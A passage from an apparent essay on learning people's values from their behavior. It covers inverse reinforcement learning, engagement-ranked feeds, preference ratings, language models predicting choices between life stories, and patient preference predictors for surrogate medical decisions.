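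Seeing Ruth in more situations does not remove the problem either, although some situations are informative if we assume a particular kind of bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied users who learn from experience but misperceive some outcomes. Suppose Ruth keeps buying a herbal sleep remedy that works on 40% of nights, and she remembers half of the bad nights as good ones. She then thinks it works on 70% of nights, and buys it as often as an unbiased person would buy a remedy that really did. If her bias applies to every remedy in the same way, an observer who sees only her purchases can only guess whether she is biased or the remedy really works that often.

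Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes find out by intervening. If the observer secretly made the remedy fail many nights in a row, an unbiased buyer would give up on it. A buyer with strong confirmation bias would carry on, discounting the bad results because they expect good ones. The test would not distinguish an unbiased buyer from one who overlooks some good nights but no bad ones, because both notice the failures equally well. Few people would want an assistant to disrupt their sleep for this purpose.

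Values can be hard to recover even when nobody makes a mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits the behavior perfectly. In the supper example this gives the 0.85 in favor of cake. But a reward fitted this way combines what an action is worth in itself with what the person expects to follow from it. If Ruth goes to rehearsal on tired Thursdays only because the spring concert is coming, the fitted reward counts the rehearsals as valuable in themselves, and a model using it would wrongly predict that she would still go if the concert were canceled. Such errors appear only when circumstances change, as they would if Ruth took the management post.

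### What people click, reward and say they want

The same ambiguity arises in products that infer users' tastes from their behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose sole aim is to make its users happy but which can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, which automatically continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a side that thinks ahead. The model treats the preferences of the side that thinks ahead as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption.

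Suppose that after each item, a user's thoughtful side still wants more with probability *q*, and impulse keeps the user watching with probability *p*. The expected number of items watched is then 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*). If each wanted item is worth *v* and the time spent on any item is worth *W* elsewhere, the user's expected benefit is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*). The second term is the expected loss from items watched after the thoughtful side stops wanting more.

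Suppose a renovation clip is worth 3 to Ruth and the time it takes her is worth 1, with *q* at 0.8 and no impulse (*p* = 0). She watches 5 clips on average and gains 10. If better clips raise *q* to 0.9, she watches 10 and gains 20. If the platform instead adds cliffhangers that raise *p* to 5/6, she also watches 10, but gains only 5. The platform sees her sessions double in both cases. If it keeps strengthening the cliffhangers, her sessions lengthen and her gain shrinks, reaching zero at 15 clips. Beyond that point she stops opening the app.

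A system can therefore end up optimizing for time spent instead of what the person values, even when its developer has no selfish motive. Kleinberg and colleagues say that more engagement does mean more benefit for content like the better clips, but that it is hard to know which kind of content a platform has.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and collected the top ten tweets that the platform's ranking algorithm had picked for each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

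The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent looking at a tweet, and Twitter's own experiments had found that it kept people on the platform longer. Participants liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the political tweets it chose less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. Overall, the tweets it chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. What people engaged with and what they endorsed therefore differed clearly for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered only one period.

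Milli and colleagues also reordered the roughly twenty tweets according to each person's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want may therefore also be biased. But the pool was small and may have held few civil tweets from opponents.

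*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what 1,396 people said they valued with how they rated AI responses. Participants first rated how much they cared about seven qualities, including factual accuracy, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, usually comparing several answers to the same prompt.

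Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest influence on ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt received 5.56 more points. On average, people who gave one of the seven qualities higher priority in the survey rewarded that quality, as measured from the text, by only 0.09 points more, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

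Part of the apparent gap between what people say they value and how they behave came from poor measures of the qualities they named. When Chen and colleagues measured each quality by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the response, the extra reward rose to 0.93 points. Someone who cares about factual answers did tend to favor models that others found factual, so the gap is not enough to conclude that people don't know what they value.

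The ratings don't show whether the reward for length is a mistake. The median response had only 57 words, so people may have wanted longer answers for good reasons. They also saw longer answers as more factual, which could reflect either real content or an illusion.

### Assuming a model of error

The most direct remedy is to assume how people make mistakes and work backward from their choices to their values. A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but make random errors. This works poorly when errors are systematic. If Ruth gives in to the same impulse every night, a model based on random errors will infer that she values giving in.

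A developer could add specific biases, such as impulsiveness, but would have to get their size right. In the supper example, if the true impulse is 1.35 and the developer assumes 0.80, the inferred values favor cake by 0.05 instead of salad by 0.50, and the advice reverses. Skalse and Abate consider it practically impossible to fully capture the real relationship between preferences and behavior with a simple model (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They also found that very mild errors in the assumed relationship can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, 2024).

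### Asking the person

Asking Ruth what she prefers still requires an assumption about how her answer relates to her values, because the answer is also behavior. If she says she prefers documentaries but spends her evenings watching renovation clips, she may value documentaries and watch the clips on impulse. Or she may value the clips and also like to describe herself as someone who watches documentaries.

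In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a "mistake model" is any assumption about where people go wrong. Asking people how they want their lives to go assumes that their answers are correct, though anything else they do may be mistaken. One participant considers this assumption better than most mistake models but still possibly wrong. Another replies that they themselves are almost certainly mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

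A system could compare people's answers with their actions instead of fully trusting either. A reader of Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, suggested treating approval as a second source of evidence. For example, people discount the future more when they act than when they say what they prefer, so a difference between the two may expose a bias. Biases that affect both would stay hidden. The system would also need some reason to favor approval when the two conflict, and the Twitter results show that approval can be biased too.

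How someone asks about a person's values also matters. In the study by Chen and colleagues, ratings of seven abstract qualities did not measurably improve predictions of which response a person would prefer. Written comments about particular conversations did better. People whose comments on other conversations more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. But adding comments raised prediction accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%, while a better model of people in general, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. The median participant had only six conversations, which may be too few to learn a person's tastes. Ruth's assistant would have far more conversations to learn from, but it should probably still ask whether she wants her Thursdays free before asking how much she values leisure.

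### Letting the person correct the model

Another approach is to show people what the system has inferred and let them change it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model first generated reasons someone might have for each choice, then condensed them into ten dimensions for each topic, such as social harmony for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films.

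Each participant made 20 choices between two options. The preference model predicted held-out choices more accurately when restricted to the ten named dimensions than when restricted to ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Some participants also saw three inferences after each choice. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could move it along a five-step scale from wanting to skip something to loving it.

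| Type of correction | Added accuracy, dilemmas | Added accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

These gains add to the gain from the named dimensions. The corrections helped most when the model had data on few choices, so they may help with rare decisions such as whether to change jobs.

In every group Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections to the one inferred from their choices alone. They did so even for films in the keep-or-remove group, where the corrections did not improve predictions. If Ruth approves a profile full of Schubert and documentaries, this may show only that she likes the description.

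The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because they measure how well the model predicts choices. If Ruth corrected her profile to remove an impulse she regrets, the model would describe her values better but predict her suppers less accurately. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean either that a correction was wrong or that it removed one of her mistakes. To tell which, we would need a later judgment from Ruth, such as whether she regretted a choice, and some reason to trust that judgment more than the choice.

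### Learning from the structure of values

No one could correct all of an assistant's inferences. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labeled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough for a system to learn the categories, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In a pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring is a bias, but it is formally very close to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias seem quite different from each other, though both are called biases. A system might then sort the labeled cases correctly but fail on new ones, however intelligent it was.

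The experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues gives the optimistic scenario some support. Language models have evidently learned enough from text to suggest which features of a choice people care about. They can identify small classes as a more likely reason than alphabetical order for a student to pick Brown over Penn State. But the experiment tested predictions of choices, so it does not show that language models can separate values from mistakes.

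Another reason for optimism is that a person's values are connected. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that the French president's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, despite never having met him. The inference works because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin surely values, such as his health. A system that knows a person's basic values and beliefs could infer many of their other values in the same way, including values about events that have never happened.

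On this account, an outcome's value is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. If catching the flu is 10 units worse than staying well, and someone believes a vaccine cuts their risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccine is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units to them. For someone who is already immune, it is worth nothing. An ordinary utility function records how much a person values the vaccine but not why. Similarly, if Ruth's quartet moved from Thursdays to Tuesdays, a model that recorded only that she protects her Thursdays would keep protecting them, while one that also recorded the reason would switch to Tuesdays.

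This structure makes it easier to extend known values to new cases, but the system still has to learn the basic values and beliefs from somewhere. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A system that already knew he hates anchovies could tell that he had misread it, but someone would have to give the system that knowledge. The management post is also a harder case than the scorpion because it involves a conflict between things Ruth values, and the system can't work out how many Thursdays the money is worth to her just from her belief that money matters.

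Knowing why someone values a thing can reveal at least one kind of mistake. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who wants to smoke only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. A system that has learned both the desire and the belief can identify the error, but it still must decide whether to serve what the smoker wants now or what they would want if they knew the facts. The five-step argument supports serving what they would want on consideration, so the system would have to predict a judgment the smoker has never made.

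## Testing the model on choices between whole lives

Predictions about considered judgments are hard to check, because most people have never made those judgments. A more practical test is to describe two lives to a person, ask which they would prefer for themselves, and see whether a model predicts the answer. This is a rough version of Russell's two films. The answers are quick rather than considered, but they at least concern the kind of question Ruth faces about the management post.

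### The life-story experiment

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave this test to a large sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Each story is three to five paragraphs long and covers a whole life, including work, family, friendships, hobbies, income and death. In one sample story, Mia grows up playing folk music in Tennessee, forms a band with her brothers, spends her tour money on cowboy boots, never marries, and dies of meningitis.

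The stories came from 28 templates, half about women and half about men. Both people in a pair were the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by no more than a factor of five. The researchers then randomly varied age at death from 60 to 90 and income from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation. They also randomly added a sentence about hardship at work or good health to some stories. This produced 21,270 distinct pairs.

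Respondents took the survey online in March and April 2025. Each saw six pairs and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They typically spent 2.2 minutes on a pair. Most came back about four weeks later for six more pairs, one of which repeated a pair from the first round. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population.

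GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and an instruction to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to answer directly with a single letter, and in the other it could reason first. The human results were unpublished at the time, so GPT-5.4 could not have memorized them.

When two options are about equally popular, the correlation between two sets of choices equals the share that match minus the share that don't. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time and disagreed 39% of the time, so the correlation was 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered directly (a correlation of 0.33) and 68% of the time when it reasoned first (0.36). Its answers are therefore a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another person's answers are.

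However, GPT-5.4 had no information about the stranger. It may have done well by picking the life that most people prefer, and by being more consistent than people. When respondents saw a pair again after four weeks, they made the same choice 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. GPT-5.4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time.

### Separating noise from differences between people

Abdel Haq and colleagues used these correlations to estimate how much disagreement comes from noise, how much from real differences between people, and how well GPT-5.4 predicts what the majority prefers.

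They assume that each person has a fixed preference for every pair. With probability *ν* the person ignores it and answers at random. Two answers to the same pair are correlated only if both express the preference, which happens with probability (1 − *ν*)². Setting this equal to the retest correlation of 0.489 gives

*ν* = 1 − √0.489 = 0.30.

People therefore behave as if they chose at random on 30% of pairs. Half of those random choices match their preference, so they pick the life they prefer about 85% of the time.

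Now let *q* be the share of people who truly prefer the first life in a pair. Two random people have the same preference with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)² and opposite preferences with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The difference between these is (2*q* − 1)². Noise in both people's answers shrinks it by the same factor as before, so

0.217 = 0.489 × the average of (2*q* − 1)².

The average is therefore 0.44. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, about 83% would prefer one life and 17% the other. Pairs surely vary, so the researchers assume that *q* follows a symmetric beta distribution, a flexible curve for shares between 0 and 1. The fitted curve has many pairs with near consensus and fewer that divide people evenly, and on average 20% of people truly prefer the less popular life.

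GPT-5.4's own retest correlations imply that it answers at random on 9% of pairs when answering directly and on 6% after reasoning. If it always knew the majority's preference, its direct answers would have a correlation with a person's choices of

(1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 2 × 0.20) ≈ 0.38.

The observed correlation was 0.326. Dividing it by the unrounded value of this ceiling gives 0.86, so Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% after reasoning. The formula treats a failed inference as a coin toss, which is right half the time, so GPT-5.4 would favor the majority's life in about 93% of pairs, or 96% after reasoning. The 86% and 92% estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so neither rules out perfect knowledge of the majority's preferences.

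### What a model of one person would have to reach

The same formulas give two benchmarks that the study does not report. A noise-free model that always picks the life most people prefer would have a correlation of 0.70 × 0.59, or 0.41, with a person's choices. A noise-free model that always picks the life that person prefers would have a correlation of 0.70, because only the person's own noise would limit the match.

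| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| Noise-free model of the majority (calculated) | 0.41 | 71% |
| The same person four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |
| Noise-free model of the person (calculated) | 0.70 | 85% |

GPT-5.4 is already within 3 to 5 points of the ceiling for a model of the majority. That ceiling is uncertain, mainly because few respondents saw the same pair. Raising or lowering the person-to-person correlation by one standard error moves the ceiling to about 73% or 68%. Either way, newer models could gain little on this test by representing Americans in general more accurately. Knowledge of the individual could add as many as 14 points more.

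A perfect model of a person would predict their answers better than their own retest does, because both answers in a retest contain noise and the model adds none. A model that reached 74% here would match retest agreement but would have closed only about a quarter of the gap between the majority model and a perfect model.

A test of a model of Ruth could be fairly short. Only pairs where the model disagrees with the majority can test its knowledge of Ruth in particular, so the tester should choose those. If the model is perfect, Ruth's answers should match it on about 85% of them. If the tester uses 13 such pairs and requires at least 10 matches, a perfect model would pass 88% of the time and a coin toss only 5% of the time. The test would take Ruth about half an hour, compared with more than two hours if the pairs were chosen at random, because the model would disagree with the majority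 on only about one random pair in five. Ruth might be less consistent on the chosen pairs than on average, which would make the test harder to pass.

### How much income a longer life is worth

A model can often predict which life people choose without capturing how much they value each part of it. To measure the trade-offs, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how strongly each randomly varied detail affected choices. Dividing the effect of longevity by the effect of income shows how much income people would give up to live longer. The human estimates were precise enough for a useful comparison on two details.

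| Detail valued in terms of income | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 44% above people's value (standard error 24) | 126% above (44) |
| Hardship at work | 32% below (18) | 75% above (48) |

Only the 126% difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the others could still be large. If people would give up 10% of their income for a few more years of life, GPT-5.4's direct answers would imply a figure of about 14%, and its reasoned answers about 23%. An assistant that relied on the reasoned answers would give up too much of people's income for longer lives.

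The reasoned answers predicted people's choices better but reflected their trade-offs less well. Other models show a similar mismatch. OpenAI's o3 predicted choices as well as GPT-5.4 did after reasoning, but gave longevity 42% too much weight and hardship 76% too much. GPT-4o, an older model, predicted choices less well, but its weights were within 5% of people's for longevity and 20% for hardship. A system that acts for someone will encounter combinations that no story covered, so it needs the right trade-offs as well as accurate predictions.

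GPT-5.4 did better on the fixed content of the stories, such as relationships, careers and community life. The researchers estimated how much income this content was worth in each of the 28 templates. The estimates from GPT-5.4's direct answers explained 84% of the variation in the estimates from people's answers and were on the same scale, while those from its reasoned answers explained 58%. In general, GPT-5.4 seems to predict well how attractive people find different kinds of life.

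GPT-5.4's choices also depended on the order of the stories, which has nothing to do with anyone's values. People slightly favored the story they saw first, while the model's direct answers favored the second, with an effect about five times as strong. In preliminary tests with GPT-4o, swapping the order changed the probability of choosing a story by an average of about 11 points when the model was at least 80% certain, and about 28 points when it was less than 60% certain. If models are least certain about the pairs that divide people, this kind of error will be most common on those pairs, where knowledge of the individual matters most.

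### Adding information about the person

The test most relevant to the five-step argument is in the study's appendix. Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and asked it to choose again. They then added the respondent's ratings, from 0 to 10, of eight attitudes that bear directly on the choices in the stories. These included the importance of a long life and of financial comfort, and willingness to take risks, work extra for more pay and trade luxuries for longevity.

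| Information about the person | Direct: correlation with person | Direct: retest | Reasoned: correlation with person | Reasoned: retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Demographics and attitudes | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 did use the person's demographics and attitudes. Adding them changed about 18% of its direct choices and 20% of its reasoned ones, whereas asking again without new information changed only 8% and 6%. But agreement with the person rose by only 1.5 points for direct answers and fell by about 1 point for reasoned ones. This implies that when the information changed GPT-5.4's choice, the new choice matched the person's about 54% of the time for direct answers and 47% for reasoned ones, which is close to chance. A perfect model of a person should be right about 85% of the time when it departs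 from the majority.

The researchers conclude that the information did not meaningfully improve predictions, and they say they cannot establish whether language models can reveal the preferences of specific individuals. They also could not estimate how much the predictions could still improve, because too few respondents shared the same demographics and attitudes to show how much such people differ.

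Eight ratings may be too little information. Marriage, music, faith and friendship appear throughout the stories, but none of the eight questions is about them. A person's choices between other stories would be more directly relevant evidence. Respondents who completed both rounds judged 11 different pairs, so a model could learn from 10 of those judgments and predict the remaining one. Han and colleagues found this kind of evidence useful when they predicted smokers' ratings of messages.

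Noise explains part of the disappointing result, since GPT-5.4 became less consistent when it had more information. We can estimate how well it would do if its answers were averaged over many runs by dividing each correlation by the square root of the retest correlation. The best result with information about the person would then be 0.41, no better than the ceiling for a model that uses only the majority's judgments.

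GPT-5.4 may also have drawn the wrong conclusions from what it learned about people. Much of the text that language models train on contains little information about its writer, so they may not learn how a person's characteristics relate to their preferences. A study of life satisfaction makes this explanation more plausible. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, gave four models the survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while those of ordinary regressions fitted to other people's answers were off by 1.37.

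The profiles therefore contained information that the language models failed to use. The models gave too much weight to education and too little to income and to how free people felt. These were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini, but a similar comparison would be informative for the life stories. If a statistical model trained on other respondents' attitudes and choices predicted individuals better than GPT-5.4 did, the eight ratings contained useful information that GPT-5.4 misinterpreted. If it did no better, the ratings probably contained too little information.

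### Predicting satisfaction with one's own life

The life stories concern strangers, but surveys of life satisfaction ask people to judge their own lives. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these judgments for more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US. Basic facts such as age, health, income and employment explained only 10% to 14% of the variation between people. With nearly everything in the surveys, the best method explained 24% to 32%. The researchers left out questions about happiness and mental health because they are too similar to life satisfaction itself.

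They put the practical maximum for survey data at about 30%, roughly half of what test-retest agreement would allow. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.55 between predictions and answers, about the same as the interview-based simulations reached for general happiness. Predictions from other kinds of data have been less accurate. In *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, models using social media text reached correlations of only 0.22 to 0.27 for happiness, and age, gender, income and education alone reached 0.23. In *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity*, the best of six algorithms explained 13% of the variation in life satisfaction.

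Research using detailed questions about personality suggests that there is much more to learn. *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits* (Mõttus, Realo and colleagues, 2024) combined people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by someone who knew them well, which made it possible to correct for measurement error and for people's tendency to describe themselves in a consistently positive or negative way. After this correction, personality predicted life satisfaction with a correlation of up to 0.80 to 0.90. Satisfaction was also fairly stable, with a corrected correlation of 0.70 over about ten years.

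These results count against the view that life ratings are largely arbitrary, so Ruth's 7 probably reflects something a model could learn. But the corrected correlations describe what perfect measurements would show, so a model with only Ruth's imperfect answers would do worse. Some of the traits most strongly linked to low satisfaction, such as feeling bored or unrewarded, also seem close to dissatisfaction itself, although the researchers tried to avoid direct overlap.

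A model can have high accuracy overall and still predict poorly for a small group. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy but a macro F1 score of 73%. Macro F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and gives each category equal weight however few people are in it. If 90% of people were satisfied, a program that called everyone satisfied would have 90% accuracy but a macro F1 of about 47%. The gap between the paper's two scores suggests that its model was much better at recognizing the larger group.

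More recent language models still predict life satisfaction ratings that vary less than people's own. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models predict life satisfaction for 93,901 people in 66 countries. Among people with similar incomes, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers. This narrower spread could come from a good model with limited information. If the available data explain 30% of the variation, the best predictions should have only √0.30, or about 55%, of the spread in the real answers. Wider predictions could simply contain more error. To tell whether the narrow spread is a flaw, we would need to know how close the predictions came for each person, which Powdthavee does not report.

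Powdthavee also changed only the income in 2,000 people's profiles. For each step up a ten-step income scale, Claude Sonnet 5 predicted 0.15 points more satisfaction. If the management post moved Ruth up three steps, such a model would predict a rise of almost half a point. Her profile might include how important leisure is to her, but it would not mention the quartet, so the prediction would reflect her higher income without accounting for the lost Thursdays.

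Even an accurate prediction of Ruth's satisfaction might not show which life she would choose. *What Do People Want?* estimated people's priorities from their stated preferences and suggests that theories of well-being may overemphasize happiness and life satisfaction and underemphasize concrete things such as family. Ruth might expect to rate her satisfaction 8 as a manager and 7 as a nurse, and still choose nursing, with her patients and the quartet.

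### Changes of mind and hypothetical lives

The 85% ceiling for a model of one person holds only if people's preferences stay fixed for four weeks and their inconsistency is noise. In that case, a model frozen in the first round would match 85% of answers in both rounds. If everyone who switched had really changed their mind, a perfect, up-to-date model would match every answer, but a model frozen in the first round would match only 74% in the second. Someone using a frozen model to look for hidden value drift would therefore need to know how much change to expect without it.

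Repeating the question at several intervals would help distinguish random noise from real changes. Noise should produce about the same agreement after a week as after a year, while real changes should make agreement fall over time. The researchers base their treatment of noise partly on Belzil and Jagelka (2025), who found in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* that inconsistency in experimental choices depends on how demanding and how rewarding it is to make an effort. This suggests that some, but not necessarily all, of the switching between life stories comes from inattention.

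Some respondents may have had no settled preference. They had to choose one of the two lives, even if they found them as hard to compare as the nurse's life and the musician's. Such a person might switch between rounds, and the calculation would treat the switch as a random choice. A good model would indicate that the person has no settled preference, but the test gives it no credit for this.

Choices between hypothetical lives avoid two problems with the way economists usually estimate the value of longevity, which is from the extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous work. That method requires workers to judge very small risks, and people who take dangerous jobs may have unusual preferences. In the abstract for *Living Large or Long?*, a talk on the human part of the research, Luttmer (2024) mentions a set of tests of whether choices between hypothetical lives measure underlying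 preferences.

But respondents did not have to live with their answers, and choosing Mia's life did not mean losing anyone they loved. If Ruth takes the management post, she will lose particular patients and evenings with three friends. A model could correctly predict which of two strangers' lives she would prefer and still be wrong about whether she would take the post.

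## Testing the model on decisions for people who can no longer answer

Hospitals regularly have to act on a guess about what a patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when an important treatment decision came up. A surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. The usual standard is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if they were able to decide. If a stroke leaves Ruth unable to communicate and her brother has to decide about a ventilator, he should choose what Ruth would want, even if he wants something else for her.

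If Ruth had written an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would accept or refuse, her brother should follow it instead of using substituted judgment. If nobody knew anything about her values, he should choose what a reasonable person would want in her place. But most people leave no directive, and many directives are too vague for the decision at hand, so surrogates often have to predict what the patient would choose. These decisions make a good test for a learned model because they require weighing a longer life against things like independence and freedom from pain.

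### How well relatives predict

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies that put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want a treatment such as resuscitation, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates' predictions were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that physicians did worse. A later review of dementia scenarios, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%.

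Discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues examined. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and another in which listening to the patient talk about their values improved accuracy.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and refuse it otherwise, so the researchers predicted that every patient would choose this way. In the scenarios with enough data for a comparison, the rule correctly predicted 78.5% of patients' choices and the surrogates correctly predicted 78.4%. These scenarios were easier to predict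 than average. The surrogates had often known the patient for decades, but other errors seem to have cancelled out any accuracy they gained from that knowledge.

### From a population predictor to a personal one

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large number of people about what treatment they would want in various situations and record characteristics such as age, gender and religion. A statistical model of how the answers vary with those characteristics would then be used to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. They imagined that doctors and families might use the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a default that a surrogate could overrule, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient could displace.

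Critics wanted the prediction to come from facts about the individual. If 80% of women like Ruth would refuse a ventilator, the predictor would recommend refusal for all of them, including the 20% who would want one. Philosophers such as Sharadin also objected that even a correct answer would not respect the patient if it came from a statistical link that played no part in the patient's own thinking. Ruth might refuse a ventilator because of what she has seen as a nurse, but not because she is a woman of 54. Mainz added that people may care how others work out their wishes, and may not want an algorithm to infer them from demographics.

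Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing the P4, a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaire answers and choices between hypothetical treatments. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population predictor might indicate that most young women would refuse it, while the P4 might predict from S's own writing that she would accept it. The P4 would also estimate how sure S would have been and how much she would have wanted her family to decide.

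### Tests of the predictors

Two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, later helped build the first prototype of a machine-learning predictor. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographics, one on information likely to be in health records, and one on richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. How much of that accuracy reflects knowledge of the individual depends on how often guessing the majority answer for everyone would have been right.

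Other researchers have given a language model some of a patient's earlier choices and asked it to predict new ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose between two treatments 48 times. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. The group's follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), used 605 synthetic patients choosing between kidneys for transplant. The kidneys differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for them.

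| Type of choice | Earlier choices shown to GPT-4 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 5 | 53% |
| Cancer treatment | 10 | 64% |
| Cancer treatment | 28 | about 70% |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 75.5% |
| Kidney transplant | 3 | 78.2% |
| Kidney transplant | 5 | 80.0% |

The cancer results for 5 and 10 choices come from an experiment in which accuracy leveled off after ten, while the 70% comes from separate experiments. In the kidney study, accuracy was 75.5% with one earlier choice from the patient, and four more choices raised it by 4.5 points. Much of that 75.5% probably came from preferences nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that lasts.

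Synthetic patients are also easier to predict than real ones in one respect. In the kidney study, a statistical formula generated their choices from three features of each kidney, so nothing else could affect those choices. Ruth might care most about whether she could still hold a bow, which no one has listed as a feature.

A few examples of a person's decisions do not always help a language model predict the others. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of moral choices about allocating kidneys, showing language models 20 of a person's decisions barely improved their predictions of the rest. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% correctly, so the examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it.

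In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a study from Singapore, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people aged over 40 train an agent built on GPT-4o to speak for them. Participants chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. After each decision, they saw what the agent recommended and why, and could correct it before the next round.

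Sim and colleagues report agreement in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a predictor now in development, cites the same figure. But in nine of the 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant agreed only after reading its reasons. The agent matched the original decision in only 56 cases, or 75%. Predicting the majority answer for each scenario would have matched 53. In this small sample, what the agent had learned about the individuals added about three correct predictions.

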